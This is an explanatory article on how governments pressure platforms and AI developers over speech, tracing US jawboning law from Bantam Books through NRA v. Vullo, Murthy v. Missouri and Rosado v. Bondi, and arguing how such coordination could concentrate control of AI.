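# Government and platform coordination as a pathway to concentrated control of AI

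## What is government and platform coordination, and why does it matter for AI?

Government and platform coordination refers to dealings through which public officials and private technology companies together shape what people can say, read and keep private online. These dealings range from friendly phone calls to binding orders. A platform is a company that hosts, ranks or generates information for a large public, such as a social network, search engine, app store or chatbot provider. Legal scholars developed most of the theory for internet providers and social networks, but the same methods now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release today's most capable general-purpose models.

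Two episodes from October 2025 show what changes when the company runs an AI model. On 12 October the social media influencer Laura Loomer posted a link to a Facebook group and tagged Attorney General Pam Bondi. Chicago residents used the group to report sightings of agents from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Two days later the group was gone, Law & Crime reports, and Bondi announced that Facebook had removed it "following outreach" from the Justice Department. The group had nearly 100,000 members, according to FIRE, a free-speech organisation whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that followed. Those members knew that the group had been removed, and roughly when and why.

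On 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a Google language model that had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her and made up links to news stories to support it. She asked what Google would do to stop Gemma producing similar falsehoods, and told the company to shut the model down until it could control it (Blackburn, 2025). Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. Blackburn had a real grievance, but her request concerned what the model would tell anyone who asked in future, rather than an existing post that Google could delete.

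Such a change is hard to interpret from outside. The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that a day later the chatbot declined to discuss past elections, and that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The chatbot continued to contradict President Trump about inflation. The case shows how fast an answer can change for every user at once, though it is not an example of pressure on a company, because the chatbot is a government product.

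### Why governments go through companies

A state that wants to suppress a message can pursue the people who spread it, and there were few of them when publishing was expensive. When the Nixon administration tried to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam, it had only a few newspapers to take to court, though it still lost. The internet allowed far more people to publish. *Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) argues that if each prosecution costs the same and the enforcement budget is fixed, doubling the number of speakers halves the share of them that the state can reach. Film studios had the same problem when they tried to suppress DeCSS, a program that got round DVD encryption, because copies kept appearing on new sites around the world.

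A government that has trouble acting against speakers directly can pressure a company that their messages have to pass through. Kreimer calls this censorship by proxy. He finds weak links among the companies that carry a message, the search engines and directories that direct people to it, and the suppliers of equipment or payment services that a site needs. New York's attorney general, for instance, had trouble reaching offshore gambling sites, so in 2002 he got PayPal to agree to stop handling New Yorkers' bets. One agreement took the place of many prosecutions, and under such agreements the company bears most of the cost of enforcement.

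Companies have little reason to resist government pressure. A single customer brings in very little money, while an official's displeasure could cost a lot. Kreimer observes that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. He therefore expects companies to block even lawful material if it is close to the legal limit. Their users then avoid such material too, for fear of being cut off.

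*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes the regulation of speech as a relationship among three groups: states, the private companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and speakers of all kinds, from newspapers to protesters to trolls. The twentieth-century model included only states and speakers. States still regulate speakers directly, with fines and prison, which Balkin calls "old-school" regulation. In "new-school" regulation, they threaten or co-opt the companies to get them to police speakers. The companies also govern speakers through terms of service and code. Speakers can sometimes push back against both states and companies by protesting.

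New-school regulation usually involves what Balkin calls collateral censorship, in which the state tells company A to silence speaker B or face punishment. A social network lacks the interest in defending a stranger's post that a newspaper has in defending its reporter's words. B also gets no hearing, since a company employee or an algorithm decides, and no court has to find that the speech was unlawful. Balkin also describes a feedback loop in which political pressure pushes companies to build better tools for watching and filtering their users, and those tools make the companies more useful to governments. Once a company has built the tools, it can no longer claim that it can't do what a government asks.

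Balkin was writing about companies that carry other people's speech, so his triangle fits chatbots imperfectly. A chatbot provider generates the words itself, which makes it more like a newspaper than a social network. By Balkin's reasoning, it might therefore defend its output harder than a social network defends its users' posts. That seems doubtful for any single answer to a political question, because one answer is worth almost nothing to the company. There is also no outside speaker who can sue over a removed post.

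### The forms of coordination

Officials and companies deal with each other in seven main ways, listed here roughly from least to most compulsion. The order is rough because a threat can change a company's behavior more than a contract does.

1. Information sharing: a company hands over data, or officials pass on a warning, and neither has to. Kreimer cites eBay, which volunteered its enormous stock of data to law enforcement during the "War on Terror".
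2. Persuasion: an official asks and gives reasons. Under a "good corporate citizenship program" that apparently dates from 1999, FBI agents asked internet providers to take down websites that the Constitution protected but the bureau thought contrary to the public interest. One target was a video about an imaginary New Year's Eve attack on Times Square.
3. Threats: the official conveys that refusal will bring punishment, which makes the pressure coercion (US courts have their own test for this). In the lawsuit over the Chicago group, Judge Jorge Alonso concluded that officials had effectively threatened Apple and Facebook with prosecution, the Miami Herald reports. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds while the case continues, on 17 April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.
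4. Purchase: a government that buys a company's services can write conditions into the contract, and can take its business elsewhere.
5. Legal orders: the state demands data or the removal of content, with the force of law. The Department of Homeland Security sent Meta two summonses in September 2025 for the names, email addresses and zip codes of people who used a Pennsylvania community-watch group's pages, according to a lawsuit that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes. Some laws go further and leave it to the platform to decide what must come down. Molly Land counts Germany, France, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union among the places that have joined China, Turkey and Thailand in passing them.
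6. Licensing: the company needs permission before it may operate or publish. The English Crown once controlled printing presses this way. Balkin points out that delay then favours the government, because nothing appears until an official gets round to deciding.
7. Part ownership: the state becomes a shareholder. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity.

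Americans use "jawboning" to mean informal pressure by officials on a private company to change what speech it carries or produces. The term covers both persuasion and threats. *Jawboning against Speech* (Duffield, 2022), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists bullying, threatening and cajoling as forms of it. Calling something jawboning therefore doesn't settle whether it was wrong, because cajoling is ordinary politics, while threatening may be unconstitutional.

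Both the state and the company benefit from these dealings. The state gets access to data the company already holds and to technical skill, since companies can find and remove content far better than most governments can. It can also distance itself from the result, because when Apple removes an app under Apple's rules, no official has signed an order. The company keeps its access to a national market, avoids trouble with the government, and sometimes gets legal protection. Notes on a talk by Balkin, *HLR Free Speech Symposium* (2014), describe a trade in which an internet provider gives the government access to data in exchange for immunity for doing so. Similarly, OpenAI's offer of equity would ease political pressure on the company over the risks of its models and over whether Americans should share in the industry's profits, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls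 AI deeper into Washington*.

### Capture, and cooperation that is not capture

Exchanges like these can lead to capture, where an institution serves the interests of a party it should be independent of. The state can capture the company, the company can capture the state, or both can happen at once.

The removal of Eyes Up, an app for monitoring ICE, is a small example of the state's influence over a company. According to FIRE, which presents the plaintiffs' side, Apple had examined the app closely and approved it. The next month, Bondi demanded that Apple remove a different app, ICEBlock, and Apple took down several ICE-related apps, including Eyes Up, under a rule against "mean-spirited" content. If this account is right, Apple used its own rules to serve an official's purpose, though a few removals do not make it a captured company.

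The proposed OpenAI stake illustrates how a company could capture the state. A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would profit when OpenAI did, while also deciding how strictly to regulate it. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The example is hypothetical, because in July 2026 the stake was only reported to be under discussion. The shares would also give the government leverage over OpenAI.

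The clearest example of the government and companies both escaping outside checks predates modern AI. In the 2000s, several US telephone companies voluntarily gave federal authorities the call records of tens of millions of Americans, as Kreimer recounts. The National Security Agency collected the records in secret. Because the companies were not compelled, judges had no order to examine, and customers could not object to a programme they did not know about. Both sides escaped these checks only until *USA Today* exposed the programme in May 2006.

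Joint capture is the lasting form of government and platform coordination, in which those who control the government and those who control leading AI systems serve each other's interests, and outside checks no longer constrain either group.

Much of the cooperation between governments and platforms is legitimate, and most people would want more of it. When a platform reports images of child sexual abuse to the police, or a cloud provider and a security agency share details of a cyberattack in progress, the abuse and the attack are crimes under laws that a legislature passed in public, and the victims are easy to identify. Kreimer criticizes proxy censorship but also presents the case for enlisting companies. One scholar he cites argues that internet providers will often be essential in preventing cybercrime, and another argues that enforcement through intermediaries allows democratically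 chosen law to apply online at all. Errors happen even in these cases, and Kreimer gives the example of a provider that mistakes a family photo album for child pornography.

The cases that worry critics tend to involve lawful speech, often about the officials who are complaining, and requests that leave no public record. Officials' stated motives are a poor guide to whether a case fits this description. Bondi said that the Chicago page put agents in danger, which would be a good reason for removal if it were true. Blackburn's complaint about Gemma was accurate, and it reached Google the day after a Senate hearing on how the government had jawboned technology companies into silencing Americans. It is more useful to ask whether a law already covered the conduct, whether the company could safely refuse, and whether the person affected could find out about the decision and contest it.

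### From coordination to concentrated control

The worry about AI is that coordination could give a few people power that nobody else can check, beyond causing bad decisions about particular posts. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A few companies control the leading systems. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, observes that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when the public receives it. An official who wants to influence those decisions therefore has few people to call.
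2. Each side holds powers that the other lacks. In Chesterman's account states have formidable power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while the companies increasingly control the technical decisions and the expertise. A developer cannot prosecute or tax anyone. A government, on this premise, cannot build or run a frontier model without the people who know how.
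3. Informal dealings avoid courts and legislatures. A statute needs a vote, and a prosecution needs a judge. A phone call needs neither, and Kreimer notes that when a private company does the censoring, often neither the speaker nor the audience learns that a message failed to arrive.
4. AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. Censorship and surveillance on a national scale have needed large staffs, and any of those employees might refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Balkin noticed an early form of the change in content moderation, where algorithms were taking over some of the work of employees and cost less because they have no families and take no coffee breaks. The argument extends this to much more of what governments and companies do.

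If all four hold, an alliance between a government and a few developers would have both public force and the most capable AI systems. It could use them largely out of sight of judges and legislators, and without needing so many workers that their refusal to cooperate could stop it.

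## When does US law treat pressure on a platform as censorship?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, not companies. If Facebook deletes a lawful post because its managers dislike it, the author has no free speech claim against Facebook, which has its own constitutional right to choose what it carries. A police chief who ordered the same deletion would usually be breaking the law. Officials therefore have a reason to get companies to delete posts for them, and courts have tried to prevent this since 1963. If an official uses a threat to get a post removed, the removal is in substance a government act, even if the company carries it out. The hard part is deciding whether an official has threatened a company or only persuaded it.

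### The Rhode Island book lists

Many Americans in the 1950s blamed trashy books, comics and films for violent crime among teenagers. Lakier (2026) recounts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that Supreme Court decisions had made such material hard to ban, so police and state commissions began asking shops to stop selling it. Rhode Island's legislature set up one of these commissions in 1956. Its members voted on which publications were unsuitable for minors and sent notices listing 106 of them to the book trade. The commission thanked recipients for their "cooperation", added that the local police chief had the same list, and warned that the state attorney general would act "in case of non-compliance". In some cases police officers visited a few days later to ask what the recipient had done. Nearly all recipients withdrew the titles, and in 1960 the commission boasted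 to the governor of a "new look" on the state's newsstands.

Four publishers sued after the only distributor of their books in Rhode Island gave in to the commission's pressure. The state's supreme court found no restraint on speech. It reasoned that a distributor was free to ignore the commission, which couldn't prosecute anyone, and had nothing to fear from a trial if the books were not obscene.

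The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. The commission had deliberately suppressed the books without a criminal trial, in which a prosecutor would have had to prove each one obscene. The Court didn't need to consider whether any of the 106 titles was obscene, because the commission's method was likely to take lawful books off the shelves along with any unlawful ones.

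Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought that a distributor who objected could defend the books in court, and that doing so was one of the "painful obligations of citizenship". This seems too hopeful about distributors, who sold many titles and had little to gain from defending any one of them. Kreimer found the same imbalance among internet companies.

Under Brennan's opinion, police may still talk privately to a distributor if they are genuinely trying to help it obey the law. The commission had never explained what was wrong with any of the books, and this counted against it.

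### The NRA's insurers

Lower courts disagreed for the next sixty years about what *Bantam Books* meant. Some asked whether the official had intended to coerce and whether the listener would have understood that. Others also required proof that the pressure was too strong to resist. The Supreme Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In October 2017 her department began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance programme that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed. It covered gun owners even for some criminal shootings, and the NRA later conceded that it was illegal in New York. After a gunman killed seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The NRA alleged that she told them she wanted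 to weaken it, went through a range of technical breaches in their market, and made clear that Lloyd's could avoid liability for them if it helped her campaign against gun groups. The courts had to accept these allegations, set out in the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), as true at that stage.

In April she also sent public guidance letters to the companies she regulated, encouraging them to review any dealings with the NRA and to manage their "reputational risks". She mentioned no penalty. On 9 May Lloyd's announced that it would stop insuring the NRA.

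The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 30 May 2024 that these allegations described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether a reasonable listener who knows the context could take the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An official may still criticise an organisation "forcefully in the hopes of persuading others to follow her lead", as Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote (quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024), but may not use the power of the state to do so.

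Courts weigh four factors to tell persuasion from coercion. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists the factors. They came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and Justice Sotomayor treated them with approval.

- **Wording and tone.** Vullo's letters were polite.
- **Regulatory authority.** Vullo could open investigations, refer cases for prosecution and impose large penalties through settlements.
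- **Whether the listener perceived a threat.** One company allegedly told the NRA that it had to drop the group for fear of losing its New York licence.
- **Mention of adverse consequences.** The letters contained none, but the alleged offer to Lloyd's did. Sotomayor treated "comply and I'll look the other way" as no different from "comply or I'll prosecute".

The factors don't settle a case by themselves. The Second Circuit applied them to the same allegations in 2022 and found no coercion, partly because it read the letters on their own and treated their polite wording as decisive. The Supreme Court read the letters together with the Lloyd's meetings and Vullo's powers. The Court also held that Vullo could not use real breaches of insurance law as leverage against the NRA's speech.

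Lakier argues that the decision sides with the courts that looked at intent, so even a weak or failed threat is unconstitutional. That is a fair reading, but Sotomayor presented the rule as settled law and didn't overrule the narrower decisions by name. Derek Bambauer, another law professor, thinks the Court gave no real framework for future cases.

### How the NRA won the rule and lost the case

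The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit, which ruled for Vullo again on 17 July 2025, this time on the ground of qualified immunity. That defence protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had put the illegality of their conduct "beyond debate". The earlier cases concerned pressure on speakers or on companies that carried speech, such as book distributors and billboard owners, whereas Vullo had pressed insurers about insurance. The judges added that they could not reasonably expect Vullo to have got the constitutional question right in 2018 when they had got it wrong in 2022. They ordered the trial court to dismiss the remaining claims.

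The NRA (2026) objected that, on this reasoning, an anti-abortion governor could have forced insurers to drop the abortion-rights group NARAL and paid nothing. The Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* similarly objects that immunity now depends on whether an earlier case had nearly identical facts. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The 2024 rule stands, but the NRA gets no damages from Vullo.

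The immunity ruling should matter less for platforms than for insurers because a social network, like the Rhode Island distributor, carries other people's speech. Qualified immunity also doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop. But careful officials may still escape damages. In a 2007 case, the Second Circuit thought a jury could find that police and FBI agents had coerced a man into taking his film off the internet, but it gave them immunity because their hints were much weaker than the threats in *Bantam Books*.

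### A sheriff with no power over Visa

Officials can coerce companies they don't regulate. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified-ads website. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he instead wrote to Visa and MasterCard, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked each company for a contact person within a week. Both companies cut off the whole site, though adult ads were only one of its eleven categories.

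Techdirt reported that the trial judge refused to order Dart to stop because Dart had no legal authority over the card companies. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, disagreed. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, Posner (2015) wrote that a sheriff may not threaten companies with prosecution to silence someone else, even if other agencies would have to bring the charges and even if the threat is empty. Dart could still denounce Backpage.

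Visa had sworn that it never felt threatened. Posner gave this little weight, since an executive would hardly admit to fearing a sheriff and Visa's internal messages suggested that the company did feel threatened. Dart's spokesman had emailed that the tone of the next day's press conference would depend on whether Visa cut ties with Backpage that night. One Visa employee told another that such messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Visa and MasterCard also gave in quickly because they had little money at stake. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, while the two companies together took in more than $22 billion.

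### Coercion, conversion and retaliation

*Bantam Books*, *Vullo* and *Backpage* are all coercion cases, in which the wrong is the official's threat. The company that received the threat can sue, though it rarely wants to. The speaker the official was trying to silence can also sue, as the publishers, the NRA and Backpage did. A threat breaks the law even if the company ignores it, but a speaker suing in federal court also needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), who objected to federal pressure on social networks, lost because they lacked standing.

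Under a different theory, the government has turned the company into a state actor, so the First Amendment applies to the company's own decision. This theory appeals to users because they can sue the platform as well as the official, but it doesn't help the company, which would be a defendant. Under the test from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, a state is responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such "significant encouragement" that the choice was really the state's.

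Users seldom meet that test. In the 1990s, members of Congress allegedly threatened the funding of National Public Radio (NPR) over its plan to broadcast commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner on death row, and NPR cancelled them. A court dismissed Abu-Jamal's case, reasoning that NPR still had a choice because Congress controlled only a small part of its money. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana, later read the test far more broadly. In the case that became *Murthy*, it found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had broken the law merely because platforms relied on its advice about health misinformation.

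Retaliation concerns punishment for something already said. The natural plaintiff is whoever the government punished, so a company can sue over its own speech, as the AI developer Anthropic has done. The company must show that the law protected its speech and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The official can respond that she would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Standing is easier here because the company suffers the loss itself, while people whom an official hurts indirectly have a harder time. The Second Circuit gave Vullo immunity on this claim too, because she had punished the NRA's insurers rather than the NRA itself, and the court's earlier cases all involved direct punishment.

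### One email from three officials

Suppose a social network receives this email about a lawful post: "We think this is false and is hurting people. Please consider taking it down." The wording is mild and mentions no consequences, so two of the four factors favour the sender, while the other two depend on who the sender is.

If she works for a health agency that can't fine, prosecute or license anyone, the company loses nothing by refusing. This is persuasion under *Vullo*, and a user could win only under something like the Fifth Circuit's broad version of conversion. The answer could change if an official with power over the company joined the conversation.

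A prosecutor's email is more worrying, because the company's lawyers will wonder why she is writing about a lawful post. The Fifth Circuit thought that requests were coercive simply because they came from the FBI. Lakier considers this inconsistent with *Vullo*, which made authority relevant but not decisive. One polite email is therefore probably not coercive by itself. A follow-up asking what the company had done about the post would bring the case close to *Bantam Books*, and a reference to a criminal statute would bring it close to *Backpage*. If the prosecutor thinks the post is illegal, she can protect herself by naming the law and explaining how the post violates it.

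The hardest case is the regulator who is about to rule on the company's merger, because everyone will think of the merger even if she doesn't mention it. In a similar 1984 case, *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope*, a town official wrote to a bank suggesting that it remove some billboards from its land. The bank hoped to develop the site and agreed, partly to stay in the town council's "good graces". The appeals court found no coercion because the council had applied too little pressure. *Vullo* makes that result doubtful, as a promised favour can now count as a threat. A judge would still want evidence that the regulator meant to link her request to the merger, such as the timing of her email or a phone call about the deal. The company's private fear would help the user's case but wouldn't prove the regulator's intent.

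### Is a request without a threat harmful?

Some scholars think courts should let officials try to persuade platforms, even rudely. Daphne Keller, who writes on platform law, argues that voters elect politicians to advance their policies, and that it would be undemocratic if politicians lost the right to voice those policies once in office. Ashutosh Bhagwat argues that under the Fifth Circuit's broader test, the FBI would violate the First Amendment if it told a platform that an account was a front for the terrorist group ISIS and persuaded the platform to close it.

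In *Bantam Books*, the Authors League of America took the opposite view, telling the Court that any official list of objectionable books would keep them out of shops, with or without a threat. It was probably right about the effect, as Lakier concedes, but the Court didn't adopt its rule. The League's argument is stronger when the pressure is secret. A company and its users can answer a president who attacks the platform in a speech, but outsiders can't answer a private email, and officials have no general duty to publish their calls and letters as they must publish laws. Dart, for instance, never had to defend in public his far-fetched suggestion that Visa might be an accomplice to sex trafficking. But he also made threats, so his case is weak evidence about requests that contain none. A ban on all secret requests would stop the warning about ISIS, so disclosure looks like a better remedy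 than prohibition.

Lakier would keep the requirement of a threat but count more things as threats, including bad publicity. On this view, Dart could hold his press conference, but he couldn't offer to soften it in return for compliance. Judges have been reluctant to go that far, or to find that a single legislator can coerce anyone. When Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book about COVID-19, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Amazon could not reasonably have feared one senator. By that reasoning, Senator Blackburn's demand that Google shut down Gemma was lawful persuasion. Lakier replies that some legislators, such as committee chairs, can schedule hearings or influence funding, so courts should consider the particular legislator's power.

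Nearly all of these cases are about removing speech. Lakier found no court that had decided whether officials may coerce a company into carrying or promoting speech, though President Nixon's aides pressed television networks for friendlier coverage. This open question matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because an official who objects to a chatbot's answer will often want it to give a different one.

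## What have the jawboning lawsuits proved and stopped?

Two lawsuits have done the most to test the rule against coercing social networks, and neither reached a trial. *Murthy v. Missouri*, against the Biden administration, lasted nearly four years. The plaintiffs obtained many internal emails, lost in the Supreme Court, and then settled with the Trump administration, which agreed with them. *Rosado v. Bondi*, the case about the Chicago Facebook group, took nine months. Its plaintiffs knew much less about what officials had said in private, but they won, largely because the officials had boasted in public.

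### How *Murthy v. Missouri* failed

The attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued on 5 May 2022, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. Several social media users joined them, including Jill Hines, an anti-vaccine activist from Louisiana. They alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election, and a news report about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter.

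Judge Terry Doughty, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, let the plaintiffs collect internal documents before he ruled. The documents showed that after President Biden accused platforms of "killing people", Facebook told the Surgeon General it was "keen to find a way to deescalate". By Doughty's account, Facebook also said it was limiting the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but contained no "actionable misinformation". In 2023 he issued a sweeping preliminary injunction against federal agencies and officials. The Fifth Circuit upheld much of it later that year but removed several defendants from it, including the State Department, for lack of evidence. It agreed with Doughty that "unrelenting pressure" from some officials had probably suppressed millions of lawful posts.

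The Supreme Court reversed in June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the Court didn't decide whether any official had coerced a platform. She added that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous".

The main problem was traceability, the part of standing that requires the defendant to have caused the plaintiff's injury. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that because officials had pressed the platforms hard and the platforms had reason to fear them, the pressure was probably at least part of the reason the plaintiffs' posts came down. Barrett wanted evidence of "specific causation", tying the pressure to the suppression of a particular plaintiff's speech.

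Hines came closest to showing that government pressure led a platform to restrict her. Facebook had restricted her pages, and the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had both contacted Facebook about vaccine posts. But Facebook began restricting her before almost all of those contacts, and it had its own rules on health misinformation and commercial reasons to enforce them. Even if a restriction followed a White House complaint, Hines couldn't show whether the complaint caused it or Facebook was simply applying its rules.

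The majority conceded that Hines could "eke out" a link between government pressure and some past restrictions, as DiResta (2026) recounts in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*. But she wanted an injunction, which requires a substantial risk of future harm, and she had little evidence that officials were still pressing Facebook. Barrett also reasoned that platforms remained free to enforce or drop their policies, even those first adopted under government pressure. So if officials had pressured Facebook into adopting a rule in 2021, and Facebook chose to keep it in 2024, an order against the officials would not help Hines.

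Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. They thought the same documents showed "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials, a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General quotes. Alito thought it was enough that the pressure had affected some of Facebook's decisions about Hines. He also warned that officials would learn from the ruling that a sophisticated enough campaign might succeed.

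The majority seems to have been right about the evidence. Lakier points out that platforms turned down many of the government's requests during the pandemic, and that officials complained about it, so a request followed by a removal doesn't prove much. Lakier also calls the lower courts' fact-finding "highly spurious". But Alito had a point about incentives. Under *NRA v. Vullo*, decided a few weeks earlier, a threat is unconstitutional even if it fails, but *Murthy* requires most people who might sue over one to prove that it worked.

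### What the settlements forbid

The ruling removed the injunction but didn't end the case. In Louisiana, Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to seek more documents that might prove their standing. He suspended that search on 3 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office and declared in an executive order that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Two of the original plaintiffs, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, later dropped out because they had joined the government they were suing, Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in a job at the health department.

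The two sides signed a settlement on 23 March 2026. It is a consent decree, which a court approves and can enforce, and Doughty signed it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. A month later the Justice Department settled *The Daily Wire v. State Department* in a similar way.

The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative media outlets, had brought that case together with Texas. They objected that the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, had promoted or funded two organisations that rated news sites for reliability, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. Both had rated the outlets as unreliable, which the outlets said had cost them advertising. NewsGuard declared that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American media. The plaintiffs replied that supporting the company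 in any way made the government responsible. The case survived a motion to dismiss, but no court decided whether that argument was right.

| | Missouri decree | Daily Wire decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The Surgeon General, the CDC, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The State Department |
| What they may not do | Threaten a platform with punishment unless it removes or demotes posts; unilaterally direct or veto its moderation decisions | Use, recommend, fund, promote or help develop tools meant to suppress, demonetise, downgrade or "fact-check" speech |
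| Whose speech is covered | The plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube | Protected speech of Americans and US media outlets |
| How long it lasts | Ten years from the court's approval | Until 31 January 2036 |
| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |

The Missouri decree is much narrower than Doughty's injunction. It doesn't bind the White House or the FBI, although the plaintiffs' story centred on the White House. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* states, in a section on general principles, that "the Government" may not threaten platforms over lawful posts, but the judge can enforce only the later paragraphs about the three agencies. The two states count as plaintiffs only through their agencies and officials acting in an official capacity, so the decree doesn't protect ordinary Missouri residents. Its list of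 platforms includes no app stores, search engines or chatbots.

Enforcement is weak too. A plaintiff who spots a violation must first tell the agency, which then has at least fifteen business days to investigate and fix it. If it doesn't, the judge can order it to retract the offending statement and declare it void. The judge can't fine the agency or do anything about a post that the platform has already removed. The agencies can still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they don't attach a threat.

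The Daily Wire decree requires more of the State Department, which must train its staff in 2030 and 2035 and send the media plaintiffs a compliance letter every year. The plaintiffs can trigger an investigation and ask for documents before they go back to court. The department may still develop tools against foreign threats and work with other governments on them. The decree will probably make officials nervous about any such work that involves American media. But the office that caused the dispute had already closed after Congress cut off its funding in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025.

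### When the defendant wants to lose

The plaintiffs presented the Missouri settlement as a verdict. Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, announced that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts about COVID-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. The decree doesn't acknowledge this, because the words she quoted come from a summary of the plaintiffs' allegations, and the decree states that it should not be read as an admission. Two of the three subjects also date from before Biden took office, as DiResta notes. Hanaway's press release said the government would pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, but the decree only lets them apply for fees. Eric Schmitt, who filed the suit as Missouri's attorney general and is now a US senator, went further. The subheading of *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*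 (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) states that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans.

The government, though the defendant, also welcomed the settlement. In a press release about this and a similar settlement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Attorney General Bondi saying that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". The release cited the Louisiana court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some plaintiffs, but did not mention that the Supreme Court had thrown out that court's injunction in *Murthy*. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled another such case, *Berenson v. Biden*, and a senior official said that the settlement "proves such injustices are over".

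Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that these documents prove very little, because by 2026 the party defending the case "wanted to lose". A defendant ordinarily accepts the restrictions in a consent decree because it fears a worse result in court, so its agreement is some evidence of the strength of the case against it. The Trump administration had no such fear, since the accusations were against its predecessor and it had been making them itself. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Biden's officials did in 2021.

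DiResta has a stake in this dispute because she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that the plaintiffs accused of helping the government censor. But the text of the decree supports her on the main point. She is less convincing when she says that the decree preserves the agencies' right "to do what they actually did", because the Supreme Court never decided what they had done.

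The settlement has some value for the plaintiffs because it will bind the three agencies under future presidents, including any who want to revive the old policies. The Washington Post's editorial board praised it as an example that later litigants could "throw back in the government's face". But the settlement also ended the search for documents that might have shown whether federal pressure caused the removals, a drawback that neither side had reason to mention.

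Public Knowledge, a technology policy non-profit, criticised the decree for missing where the danger of jawboning now lies. The timing supports this criticism, because government lawyers filed their opposition to an injunction in the Chicago case on 23 March 2026, the day the parties signed the decree. The decree doesn't bind the Justice Department, whose head was a defendant in that case.

### The ruling against Attorney General Bondi

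In February 2026, Kassandra Rosado, who ran the Facebook group, and the company behind the Eyes Up app sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security. Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for them on 17 April. He acknowledged that the officials' statements might not be direct threats to prosecute Facebook and Apple but called them "intimations of a threat", according to the Miami Herald. Following *Bantam Books*, he treated thinly veiled threats as coercion.

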